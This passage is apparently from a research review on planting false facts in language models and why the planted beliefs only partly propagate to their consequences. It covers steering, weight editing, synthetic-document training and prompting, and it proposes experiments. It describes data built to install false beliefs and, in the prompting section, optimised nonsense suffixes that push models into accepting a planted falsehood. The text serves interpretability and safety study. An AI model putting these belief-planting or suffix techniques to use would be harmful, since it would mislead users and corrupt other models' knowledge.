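- Fermi estimates: work out a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and so on how hot they run.

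Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompted models and models trained on documents used the false fact in all three kinds of test, though much less reliably in downstream tasks when the fact was egregious. Some effects reached distantly related questions, as when a model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit often installed one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest, and giving it many more rewordings of each claim did not reliably help.

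Document training also weakened the beliefs it was meant to replace. For most facts outside the egregious group, truth probes classified the false fact as true and the original fact as false. They gave similar readings for prompted models. RippleEdits lacks this kind of contradiction check, although a probe reading does not show that the model would reject the original fact if asked about it.

It is less clear how much of this the models inferred themselves. The descriptions used to generate the documents included possible implications of each fact, so some documents may have stated consequences close to those tested. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but generated them from more varied prompts, answers to direct questions hardly changed, while scores on indirect tests rose considerably. More varied documents may force the model to connect the fact with more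 of what it has learned, but they may also just mention more of the fact's consequences. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to remove every document that mentions a tested consequence, much as Shi removed leaked answers from a two-hop test.

Training on so much material about one topic can also make a model bring it up too often, even in answers to distantly related questions. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by mixing in ordinary web text and by starting each document with a marker that the model was not trained to produce. The trained models still mentioned the topic somewhat more than the original model. A model that raises a fact too readily will do well on tests of whether it uses that fact, so it is as important here as it is for steering to include questions on which the fact should make no difference.

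Slocum and colleagues measured how plausible each fact was before training by the probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. This accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between facts on most of their measures, more than the model's own plausibility ratings did. But a plausible fact may score well on the indirect tests only because the model accepted it more readily, and not because its consequences follow more easily. For the most plausible group, the original model often favoured the false version before any training, so high scores there are weak evidence of propagation.

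### Neighbouring beliefs in smaller models

A forum post, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, uses a probe to measure smaller changes in belief. The author trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on public collections of documents for three egregious falsehoods. The first is bad advice on baking cakes, such as using frozen butter in the batter. The second is the discovery of a new dwarf planet, and the third is that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where one is.

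For each falsehood, the author had a language model generate 20 statements that the falsehood should make more probable and their 20 negations, then checked them by hand. The author used a difference-of-means probe at the middle layer to assign each statement a probability before and after training. The table shows the average shifts in probability. Its last three columns come from applying the negation check and the combined score described earlier to the author's averages.

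| Model and false fact | Target | Consequences | Negations | Sum before | Sum after | Combined shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, cake baking | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 | 0.88 | 1.09 | +0.17 |
| 3B, dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.00 | 1.20 | 1.25 | +0.03 |
| 3B, mathematics | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 | 1.23 | 1.11 | +0.16 |
| 8B, cake baking | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.87 | 0.80 | +0.02 |
| 8B, dwarf planet | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.97 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
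| 8B, mathematics | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 | 0.98 | 0.88 | +0.21 |

In the 3B model, the belief about cakes rose by 0.53 and its consequences by 0.27. The second figure overstates the propagation, because part of it was a general shift towards "true". The negations of the consequences fell by only 0.06, so the sum of the consequences and their negations rose from 0.88 to 1.09. The combined score puts the change in belief in the consequences at 0.17. In the 8B model, the belief about cakes rose by 0.38 and its consequences hardly moved.

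The 8B model showed a general drift in the other direction. Its average reading for plainly true statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China", fell from 0.90 before training to between 0.70 and 0.83 afterwards. That may be why the readings for the consequences and their negations both fell in two of the three 8B runs. All three 8B sums also ended further from 1 than they began, so by this measure training made the larger model less coherent.

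The author suggested in one version of the post that the shifts point to coherent belief structures in the models rather than isolated associations. The data only partly support this, because the combined score moved clearly in three of the six runs and little or not at all in the other three. Two of those three concern the dwarf planet, where the test was weak because the models already rated the discovery at 0.94 and 0.85 before training, which left the target little room to rise. Some of the consequences were also remote, such as the statement that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. A coherent reader who learned of a new dwarf planet might hardly change their mind about that. The cake result in the 8B model is the strongest case of failed propagation, since its target moved a long way.

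With 20 statements per category, shifts of a few hundredths are also too small to interpret. Scores on unrelated control statements shifted in the 3B model but mostly not in the 8B model, so some of the 3B model's apparent propagation may have been indiscriminate. Slocum and colleagues found that larger models accepted false facts at least as strongly as smaller ones, but they asked directly about the facts and not about their consequences, so the two results don't conflict.

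### Putting the fact in the prompt

In RippleEdits, stating the new fact in a sentence beginning "Imagine that" worked better than editing the model's weights. On MQuAKE, methods that supply the new facts as text also did better than weight editing. In one such method, by Zhong and colleagues, the model breaks a question into steps, answers each step, and checks that answer against a stored list of edits. On GPT-J it passed 39 per cent of cases, against 12 per cent for MEMIT with written reasoning. A later version by Liu and colleagues reached 65 per cent on Llama 3 8B. These methods retrieve a new fact whenever a step needs it and write down every intermediate answer, so the model never has to combine the facts internally.

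Ho and colleagues removed that help by using a prompt that contained only a passage planting a false fact, followed by a multi-hop question that never named the planted object. They kept only cases in which the model rejected the passage, then tried to make it accept the claim by adding a 20-token suffix to the passage. A search tries many replacements for each token and keeps those that make the planted answer more probable, so the suffix usually reads as nonsense.

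With a suffix fitted to the direct question, all three models gave the planted answer to that question at least 97.8 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to multi-hop questions not used in the search. The instruction in the first row is the best of those the researchers wrote by hand, and they chose it using the same test questions.

| Addition to the passage | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
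|---|---|---|---|
| Best instruction | 55.1 | 46.3 | 43.9 |
| Suffix fitted to the direct question | 16.3 | 41.1 | 76.5 |
| Suffix fitted to multi-hop questions as well | 68.4 | 67.4 | 87.8 |

On Llama, the best instruction and the simpler suffix both produced the planted answer to the direct question at least 96 per cent of the time, but the instruction scored more than three times as high as the simpler suffix on the multi-hop questions. Success on the direct question is therefore a poor guide to propagation, even for two changes to the same prompt. Llama could combine the facts, since it answered 68 per cent of the multi-hop questions with the other suffix. On Gemma, the simpler suffix did much better than the instruction on the multi-hop questions. The samples are small, with 95 to 98 questions about 20 passages per model.

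The suffixes mostly worked by making the model follow the passage. When Ho and colleagues blanked out the planted answer in the passage, the models gave that answer only 12 to 15 per cent of the time. When they replaced it with another name, the models usually gave the new name. They report these controls for suffixes fitted to the direct question. A suffix fitted to several questions about the BBC might also favour British answers in general, which would help with the remaining questions about the BBC's country or time zone. Asking about an unrelated company with the same suffix would test this.

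Sutradhar and Roger (2026) combined prompting with document training in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand false facts, and before each document they put its fact in a special tag in the system prompt. They wanted the model to accept any new fact in the tag without further training. They tested it on 25 unseen facts, using the same three kinds of indirect question as Slocum and colleagues, and compared it with models trained separately on documents about each fact.

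On causal implications and Fermi estimates, the single model used the new facts nearly as often as the separately trained models did, except for events dated after its training data ended. It did less well on downstream tasks, where it more often cited the prompt as its source. Separate runs varied the number of facts the model trained on. Acceptance on simple direct questions rose from 9 per cent for the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. Since these were direct questions, the increase does not show that propagation improved at the same rate.

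Their main score also mixes propagation with how the model presents the fact. A response counts only if it acts on the false fact and never mentions the prompt as the source, even in its written reasoning. The original model scored close to zero on the indirect tests because, when it used the fact, it almost always said where the fact came from. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed about 90 per cent of new facts after training on 1,000 or 4,000 of them, but at most 20 per cent of the time did it do so without citing the prompt. A measure of propagation alone should also count correct inferences from facts that the model attributes to the prompt.

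Sutradhar and Roger added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt. It then did as well as with separate training on some tests, but they acknowledge that the model may only have learned not to mention the source. As a partial check, they used the Jacobian lens to look for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's activations. These words appeared clearly when the original model read a false fact in the tag, but much less in the trained model, even before the reinforcement learning.

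Some of the indirect questions required very little inference. A tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, and the model only had to subtract to give the company's age. One downstream task asked for a quiz question about the film stock used for *The Godfather*, which was the subject of the false fact itself. Other questions required more inference, such as naming the highest national capital in North America after reading that New York was Canada's capital and stood in the Himalayas. An average over such different questions cannot show how many steps of inference a planted fact propagates through.

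### How do these routes compare with steering?

Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare, even for one method on one model. ROME on GPT-2 XL scored 38 per cent on each compositional type in RippleEdits but 12.5 per cent on the multi-hop questions in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*. RippleEdits leaves out failed edits, but doing the same for the lower figure would raise it to at most about 20 per cent, so the rest of the gap must come from other differences between the tests. When Cao and colleagues steered GPT-2 XL, it answered 28 per cent of the questions with the new object as bridge. Steering therefore looks clearly better than weight editing if compared with the lower ROME score, and clearly worse if compared with the higher one.

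The comparison with document training is even harder. Slocum and colleagues used a model about ten times the size of Llama 2 7B, the larger of the two models in the ripple tests of steering. They asked open-ended questions instead of ones with a single right answer, and excluded responses that didn't clearly fit either version of the fact. A model that lost its old belief without gaining the new one would therefore lose points in RippleEdits, but its responses might not be counted in their tests. Document training might also propagate further only because it gives the model more information. Slocum and colleagues' 40,000 documents came to about 20 million tokens per fact, while Cao and colleagues included ten implications per edit.

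Plain fine-tuning on a few statements of the fact would be a fairer comparison, and the model has to work out much more on its own. Shi tested this kind of fine-tuning with the two-hop questions described earlier. A steering study could use the same facts and questions on the same models.

Ho and colleagues compared prompting and steering on the same items, but only with the direct question. They used a published steering vector that makes a model rely on the passage it is given rather than its own knowledge. The prompt written to accompany the vector produced the planted answer 87 per cent of the time on Llama, 52 per cent on Mistral and 90 per cent on Gemma. Adding the vector raised these figures to between 96 and 98 per cent, about as high as with the suffixes. They did not test the steered models on the multi-hop questions, and we can't assume those models would have answered them, since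 the simpler suffix reached only 16 per cent on such questions with Llama.

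## Why does propagation stop part-way?

Steering, weight editing, fine-tuning and prompting can all change a model's answer to the direct question without changing its answers to the questions that depend on it. This has several possible explanations. The change may be in a form or place that the next step of the computation doesn't use, or it may come too late in the network. Related facts may not share parameters. The model may be unable to chain facts without writing out its reasoning, even when nobody has intervened. The rest of the prompt may also bring the original fact back. More than one of these can be true at once. Most of the evidence comes from facts that models learned in training.

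### The next step does not use the change

Shi's fine-tuned models answered only 30 per cent of the bridge questions, compared with just over half for the original facts. A failure to learn the new fact can't explain this, because the models gave it 97 to 100 per cent of the time when asked directly.

To find the cause, Shi examined the phrase that stands for the bridge. In a question about the official language of Yulia Lipnitskaya's country of citizenship, that phrase is "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya". If the model has accepted that this country is Latvia, the residual stream at the end of the phrase should resemble the one it has when it reads the word "Latvia". Shi therefore had the unedited model read the sentence "This is about Latvia" and saved its activation at the last token. The distance between the two is

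distance = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the activation at the end of the bridge phrase and e is the saved activation for the new entity, both at the same layer. At layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, the median distance was 0.70 before fine-tuning and 0.79 after it. Fine-tuning had trained the model to output "Latvia" but had not brought h closer to e.

Shi then replaced h with e at one layer and changed nothing else. In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28 per cent, depending on how the model had learned the fact, to 54–55 per cent. The unedited model scored 51 per cent on the original facts with the same question format. With the replacement, Llama 3 8B reached 35–45 per cent and Qwen3 8B reached 45–51 per cent, also close to their scores on the original facts. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 per cent, so the gain did not come from disturbing the model. The fine-tuned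 models could still carry out the second step when they had the right bridge entity.

The same replacement in the unedited Qwen2.5 7B gave 68 per cent. This is the study's closest test to steering, because it changes activations in a model that was not trained on the new fact. But like the concept swaps, it changes the bridge directly rather than the original proposition.

The replacement works only in certain layers. On a separate set of questions, Shi found that replacing the bridge at layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5 7B raised accuracy from 6 per cent to about 20 per cent. Accuracy was 34 per cent when the question named the entity. Replacing the bridge in late layers did little. To find where the model stops using the bridge, Shi blocked later tokens from attending to the phrase from a given layer onwards. Blocking from layer 22 kept 86 per cent of the correct answers, and blocking from layer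 24 kept 99 per cent. The second step therefore uses the bridge from the early layers until about layer 24, a range Shi calls the reading window.

Shi's training method, LEGIBLE, adds two terms to the usual loss:

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)

L_read = ‖h_t(d) − e_t‖² / ‖e_t‖²

L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting the text of the new fact. L_read is the distance defined above, measured at layer t, where the window ends, for a description d such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya". L_keep has the same form, but it keeps the bridge fixed for three other people so that their countries don't change too. The weight w is 3. The training includes no multi-hop questions.

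With this loss, Qwen2.5 7B answered 71 per cent of the bridge questions, and the distance at layer 24 fell to 0.16. Llama 3 8B answered 62 per cent and Qwen3 8B 63 per cent. All three did better with the new facts than the unedited models did with the original ones. This was still true after excluding questions whose answers appeared in the training text (66 per cent against 53 for Qwen2.5 7B).

Shi argues that a model can chain a newly learned fact better than one it already had because its original knowledge has a milder form of the same fault. To test this, Shi used the method to retrain Qwen2.5 7B on facts it could already recall. On chains where the model could recall each fact separately, accuracy rose from 75 to 89 per cent, whereas plain fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 57 per cent.

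Shi also varied the loss's target for the bridge, keeping the rest of the method fixed. The table gives the range across the three models. Plain fine-tuning scored 30 per cent on all three.

| Target for the bridge | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The model's activation when it reads the new entity | 62–71% |
| Its activation when it is about to repeat the entity's name | 49–67% |
| Its activation at the bridge when the prompt states the new fact | 25–32% |
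| The input vector for the entity's name | 25–27% |
| The direction that makes the model say the name | 22–23% |
| Its activation when it reads an unrelated entity | 15–23% |

The fifth row gives reason to be cautious about steering vectors that mostly make the word "Rome" more likely. But the table's results come from training rather than steering, and a steering vector built from many texts about Rome might give results closer to the first row.

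A change can also be in the right form but depend too much on one name appearing in the question. Models edited with AlphaEdit, the weight-editing method that propagated poorly in tests by Slocum and colleagues, correctly answered 46 to 53 per cent of Shi's bridge questions. When the edited fact came second in the chain, so the question didn't name the fact's subject, they correctly answered 2 to 12 per cent. Steering that acts only on the tokens "Eiffel Tower" has the same weakness.

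In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models often contain the information they need to answer questions that chain facts, but in the wrong layers. They fine-tuned six models on obscure biomedical and academic facts and then asked questions such as which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo. Qwen2.5 7B recalled 99.6 per cent of the biomedical facts but answered only 12.4 per cent of the questions that chained two of them. They then copied the model's own activation for the first entity from one layer to another. Accuracy rose to 50.4 per cent with the most effective choice of layers. Copying an activation from an unrelated fact gave 19.4 per cent, so disturbing the model accounted for a little of the gain. Letting the model write out its reasoning gave 39 per cent.

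Dai and colleagues turned this into a training method that pulls the entity's activation in a middle layer towards its activation in a later one. It nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions in two Qwen2.5 models and raised it by about 20 per cent in two Llama 3.2 models. But when Shi tried the method, it did worse than plain fine-tuning, scoring 23 per cent on Qwen2.5 7B and 11 per cent on Llama 3 8B. Both facts in each of Dai and colleagues' chains were new to the model, while Shi's models already knew the second fact. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* found that chains of two new facts are especially hard. Shi and Dai's team agree that the information is in the wrong place, but disagree on what the bridge should look like.

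### The change comes too late

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and the second step of a chain can't begin until the first is complete. If the model identifies the bridge entity late, the remaining layers may not contain the second fact.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) proposed this explanation after studying six Llama and Pythia models, all now old. One of their prompts was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To see what an activation represented, they pasted it into a second prompt that led the model to describe it. Activations from the end of "Imagine" produced the bridge, John Lennon, mostly when they came from early layers. Activations from the final token produced the answer, Yoko Ono, but only when they came from later layers.

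They then compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it could state both facts. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model was right and 11.9 when it was wrong. That fits the explanation, but the pattern is weak in the other models, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge appeared slightly earlier when the model was wrong.

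The main test was back-patching, copying an activation from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and running the rest of the model again. This gives the model a second chance to use its early layers. In 32 to 66 per cent of the failures, back-patching produced the right answer for at least one pair of layers. These figures are upper limits on what the method could achieve, because a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs and one success was enough. Some of the successes may also be accidental, because even unrelated activations helped a little in the experiment by Dai and colleagues. That experiment is also evidence that information arriving too late is not the whole explanation. Many of the most useful activations came from early layers, and moving them forward to the middle of the model helped, so in those cases the information had been available early enough.

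Later layers may lack a fact that the model knows if that fact never appeared in two-hop training questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model from scratch on invented facts, only some of which also appeared in two-hop training questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if their second fact had appeared in two-hop training, but always failed if that fact had appeared only on its own, even though it had formed the bridge correctly by layer 5.

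According to Zhang and colleagues, this happens because the lower layers can answer a single-fact question by themselves, so the upper layers only pass the answer on and never learn to look up the fact. When the researchers made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four and ran the input through twice, the model could answer the questions it had failed. Back-patching does something similar without retraining. If ordinary language models work the same way, a steered bridge could be correct and still reach layers that can't supply the second fact.

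Researchers disagree about how strictly the reasoning steps follow layer order, but the order is clear in small models trained for multi-hop reasoning. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) patched the intermediate entities of four-step questions one at a time. Patching the first entity had the most effect at layer 1, the second mainly at layers 2 and 3, and later entities at deeper layers.

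Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found a different pattern in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE questions. In four-hop questions, Llama 3's final answer first became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge became readable at the subject's name later, at layer 5.6. That could not happen if the model had to complete each step before starting the next. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall likely answers from the wording of the whole question, and attention in later layers then selects among them.

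This doesn't overturn the account in *Hopping Too Late*, because Liu and colleagues saw no inversion in two-hop questions, where the bridge appeared at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1. Readings from early layers are noisy, although the researchers filtered them in several ways. An answer that can be read early also may not affect the output. In GPT-J, corrupting early activations at the end of the question did more harm than corrupting them at the subject's name, but in Llama 3 8B it did much less.

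Still, early recall would limit what steering can do. The model might associate the words "Eiffel Tower" and "prime minister" with a French politician before it has worked out any country, and steering at an earlier layer would not necessarily prevent that.

The existing ripple tests of steering don't show a simple effect of depth. Cao and colleagues started steering relatively later in GPT-2 XL than in Llama 2 7B, yet GPT-2 XL did better on the bridge questions. We would expect the opposite if late steering were the main problem. The two models differ in many other ways, so a proper test would vary the layer within one model.

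### Related facts may not share parameters

A weight edit affects a second fact only if the model's answer about that fact depends on the weights that changed. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, measure this overlap with a score they call GradSim:

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇_θ P(a_x | q_x), ∇_θ P(a_y | q_y))

θ stands for the model's weights, q_x is a question about the fact to be edited, and a_x is its original answer. q_y and a_y are the question and answer for a related fact. Each gradient lists how the probability of an answer would respond to a small change in each weight. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

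The reason to expect a connection is that a small weight change Δθ alters the second answer's probability by about

ΔP(a_y | q_y) ≈ Δθ · ∇_θ P(a_y | q_y)

An edit that moves the weights along the first fact's gradient will also change the second answer if that answer's gradient points in a similar direction, but will barely change it if the two gradients are perpendicular.

Qin and colleagues computed GradSim for RippleEdits questions after ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. GradSim correlated with how well the edits propagated, with a coefficient of up to 0.85. But the data fall into two clusters, which they think correspond to successful and failed edits. A gap between clusters can produce a strong correlation even if GradSim predicts little within either one.

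Nothing in the formula refers to logic, so two facts with similar gradients should move together even if they contradict each other. Qin and colleagues found this with negation. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, both models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". Across many edits, the new answer became more likely after the negated prompt almost in proportion to its rise after the affirmative one. The gradients for the two prompts were very similar. (The paper's abstract links its failure cases to very low similarity, but in this case high similarity goes with the failure.)

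The edited models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks. For that question, the gradient for "Syria" was closer to the edit's gradient than the one for "Arabic" was. Low similarity did coincide with failure when the researchers edited a fact in one language and asked about it in another. In Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, most similarity scores between the two languages were near zero, and few edits carried over.

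A high score means only that the second answer will change, not that it will be correct. Qin and colleagues compute the score from the original answers, "United States" and "English". An edit that makes "United States" less likely may also make "English" less likely, but that alone doesn't make the model answer "Arabic". They acknowledge that they have shown correlation, not causation.

GradSim doesn't apply directly to steering, which leaves the weights alone. The matching quantity would use the gradient with respect to the activation h at the steered position:

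ΔP(a_y | q_y) ≈ αv · ∇_h P(a_y | q_y)

When steering is weak, an answer should shift if the steering vector aligns with this gradient. A vector could therefore make both a statement and its negation more likely, for much the same reason that a weight edit can. Measuring this alignment for a set of consequences would take little compute and would show in advance which ones a given vector is likely to affect.

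### The model may be unable to chain the facts

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families could chain facts that each model had already given correctly one at a time. Without written reasoning, the models correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of two-hop questions and at most 12 per cent of four-hop ones. Similarly, in *Omanic* (2026), models got only about 60 per cent of the multi-hop questions right even when they answered every single-hop question correctly.

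A steering test with long chains or obscure facts could produce almost no correct answers even if the steering worked perfectly, because models often fail such questions even without steering. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, the strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 60 per cent of two-hop questions correctly but only 34 per cent of three-hop ones. Every model was at or near chance on four hops. Claude Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31 to 52 per cent on a subset of better-known facts. These tests date from January 2026, and the trend across models was upward, so newer models may do better.

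Putting the facts in the prompt can make chaining far easier. When Detkov and colleagues did this using invented names, with 16 other chains mixed in, all three models answered every two-hop question correctly. This is probably because attention can retrieve a fact from the prompt at any layer, whether or not later layers have stored it. This may partly explain why facts introduced by prompting often propagate further than those introduced by weight editing.

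But models can't always chain what is in the prompt. When Detkov and colleagues listed the links of a random network instead, the same models could name a direct neighbour of a point at least 99 per cent of the time, but a point two links away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports failure on an even simpler task in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them. Guessing would score 33 per cent, and the best models scored about 50 per cent. Most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

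Models need many training examples to learn to chain facts. In Yao and colleagues' larger dataset, three-hop questions required at least 10 times as many training examples as two-hop questions, and four-hop questions required 100 times as many. The main cause was the number of possible combinations of relations. Training on the shorter chains first reduced these factors to 2 and 5.

They also prove that, for some sets of relations, the number of layers L must grow with the number of steps k:

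L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits used for each number, d is the width of the residual stream and H is the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on which person the question is about. With 16-bit numbers, the bound for the smallest GPT-2 is one layer per 1.2 million steps. The bound supports the idea that chaining uses up depth, but it places no practical limit on two-hop questions.

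Poor chaining can explain much of why Shi's models scored below 100 per cent with the original facts, but it can't explain why they did worse with the new ones. It may not be a fixed limit, because retraining a model on facts it already knew improved its chaining.

### The original fact comes back

A steering vector changes a few positions and leaves the rest of the prompt as it was. In Othello-GPT, later layers used the unchanged moves to restore a flipped disc. In a question about the Eiffel Tower, later layers could similarly use any unsteered mention of the tower to restore Paris as its location.

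One of Shi's experiments shows something like this in a language model. When the training loss acted on the bridge at layer 10 of Qwen2.5 7B, the bridge was right early on, but by layer 24 its distance from the new entity had risen again to 0.56, most of the way back to the original 0.70. When the loss acted at layer 24, the distance there was 0.16. Accuracy fell less than one might expect. Models trained at the earlier layer answered 57 to 59 per cent of the bridge questions, compared with 62 to 71 per cent for those trained at the later one, and both did far better than plain fine-tuning.

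This drift could affect steering more than training. Training changes the weights that retrieve the fact, but adding a vector at one layer leaves those weights unchanged, so the next layer can still retrieve the original fact. Adding the vector at several layers would counteract this, as it did in the Othello experiments.

The model may also get its answer without using the steered position. When Shi blocked later tokens from attending to the bridge phrase from early layers onwards, the models lost only 40 to 48 per cent of their correct answers. For the remaining correct answers, the model may have computed the bridge from the person's name at the final token or, as Liu and colleagues suggest, recalled the answer from the wording. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the first fact. Steering the bridge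 phrase would not block these other ways of reaching the answer, much as removing the country from a vision-language model usually left its answer about the capital unchanged.

### Telling the explanations apart

Some of this evidence applies more directly to steering than the rest. The training results of Shi and of Dai and colleagues, the upper-layer failures that Zhang and colleagues found, and the GradSim correlations all concern facts that models learned through weight changes, so they are only suggestive for steering. Shi's bridge replacements and attention blocking are more relevant because they intervene in a running model and some of them used models with no new facts. The limits on chaining apply however a researcher changes the fact.

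For a steered model, the chaining test should come first, since it requires no steering and shows which questions are worth asking.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it | Experiment that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| The next step does not use the change | The direct answer changes, but the bridge still resembles the old entity at every layer in the reading window. | Keep the steering on and replace the bridge with the model's activation for the new entity. Accuracy should rise to the unsteered model's level on the original facts. |
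| The change comes too late | The bridge comes to resemble the new entity, but only in late layers. | Copy the late activation into an earlier layer, with an unrelated activation as a control. This should help only if the activation already has the right form. |
| Related facts do not share parameters | Gradient similarity predicts which answers move better than logic does, and negations move with the target. | Compare consequences that follow equally strongly from the target but differ in gradient similarity. |
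| The model cannot chain the facts | The unsteered model fails the same chains with the original facts. | Keep only the chains that the unsteered model completes. Any failures that remain need another explanation. |
| The original fact comes back | The bridge resembles the new entity just after the steered layer and drifts back later. | Repeat the steering at later layers, or block attention to the subject's name after the steered layer. Either should improve propagation. |

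## What does partial propagation show about how beliefs are stored?

Suppose a steered model outputs that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but still outputs that the Seine runs through the tower's city. This failure alone doesn't show what the model had stored before steering, because at least four kinds of storage could produce it.

### Four hypotheses

The model may store the tower's location in one shared record and use it for every question that depends on the location. It may instead have separate records for different wordings and tasks. One might be used to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in", another to link the tower to the Seine, and another only to plan a trip. Separate records would normally agree, because they all come from text about the same world. The model may also store the location once but fail to use it in some computations that depend on it (an unread record). Finally, the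 model may have no stored belief for the vector to change, in which case steering only creates an output bias towards certain words.

The table shows what each hypothesis predicts when a vector succeeds on the direct question. Routine behavior here means anything the model does when it isn't asked about the tower's location, such as writing a walking tour of Paris.

| Hypothesis | Paraphrases | Negations | Bridge questions | Routine behavior |
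|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared record | Change together | Change in the opposite direction | Change about as often as the unsteered model completes the same chains | The tour leaves the tower out |
| Separate records | Change if they resemble the texts behind the vector | May keep their old answers | Mostly keep their old answers | The tour still includes the tower |
| Unread record | Change together | Change in the opposite direction, if the model consults the record when judging sentences | Change for some kinds of question and not for others | Changes only where the task consults the record |
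| Output bias | Change if "Rome" is the answer | Often move the same way as the target | Get the old answer, or "Rome" itself | "Rome" turns up where it doesn't belong |

These predictions hold only for consequences that were not used to build the vector. Otherwise, the vector could change many separate records at once, which would look like a change to one shared record.

### Why one kind of failure can't decide

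All four hypotheses can explain why the steered model still names the Seine. If the model keeps separate records, the vector may have missed the one that links the tower to the river. If the changed record went unread, the step that looks up the river didn't use the new city. If the vector only biased the output, the model never represented a new city for that step to use. Even a shared record fits, if the model can't chain the two facts or the vector acted too late.

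The failure tells us little about how the belief is stored. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of the right answer, the Tiber, is 0.5 with a shared record (about the rate at which Shi's untouched models completed such chains), 0.2 with an unread record, 0.1 with separate records and 0.05 with an output bias. A wrong answer then favours an output bias over a shared record by only 1.9 to 1 (0.95 to 0.5). A right answer would be more informative, favouring a shared record over an output bias by 10 to 1.

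Asking more questions of the same kind adds limited evidence, because the failures are unlikely to be independent. A vector that acts too late in the network would spoil every answer, so ten failures would favour the output bias by less than the ratio of about 600 to 1 that independent failures would give.

Combining different kinds of question narrows the possible explanations more. If negations move in the right direction, a simple output bias becomes unlikely. It is harder to distinguish separate records from an unread record. When Claude named a French author but went on writing in Spanish, it may have had two records of the language, or one that it didn't use when writing. Low gradient similarity between two facts is some evidence for separate records. Dai and colleagues copied a model's own activation to another layer. If this repairs the answer, it is evidence for an unread record,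 because the information must already have been in the model. Shi's bridge repair inserted the new entity from outside, so it fits separate records equally well.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* raises the further possibility that a language model simulates the many writers whose text it was trained on and has no single set of beliefs. An intervention might then change what one simulated writer believes, while the next question prompts the model to simulate another. The paper notes that when an edit fails to spread, researchers can't easily tell whether the cause is the editing method, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or its continued imitation of its training text.

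### Beliefs and other stored information

Not everything a mind stores is a belief. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, gives the example of grammar. People can usually tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical, presumably using stored information about grammar, but most could not state the rules and would not naturally say they believe them. Stich calls states of this kind subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief.

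Stich finds two differences between these states and beliefs. People can normally become aware of their beliefs and report them. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose your language system stores a grammatical rule r, and you come to believe that if r holds, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, though a linguist who explicitly believes r probably will. Your stored rule affects your judgements about sentences, but it doesn't combine with your beliefs to produce new ones.

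By this criterion, the variety of inferences a steered state can enter matters more than its score on any one kind. A vector might change nearly every answer about where the tower is and still produce something more like a stored rule than a belief. When researchers changed the line length Claude reported, its line breaks stayed in place. The count that kept them there looks like a subdoxastic state, since it controlled one activity and apparently did not influence the model's answers.

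The Chomsky example also suggests a test for steered models. A researcher could give the model two arbitrary rules, that a parcel goes in the blue van if the Eiffel Tower is not in Paris and in the red van if the tower is not in Rome, and then ask which van the parcel goes in. Nothing in the training text links the tower to a van, so no separate record could supply the answer. The unsteered model should answer "red", and a steered model that reasons from the tower being in Rome should answer "blue". A vector that only makes the model attend to the word "Rome" would favour "red", because the two words appear in the same rule. The researcher would also need to repeat the test with the colours swapped, in case the model is biased towards one of them.

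### Four standards for language models

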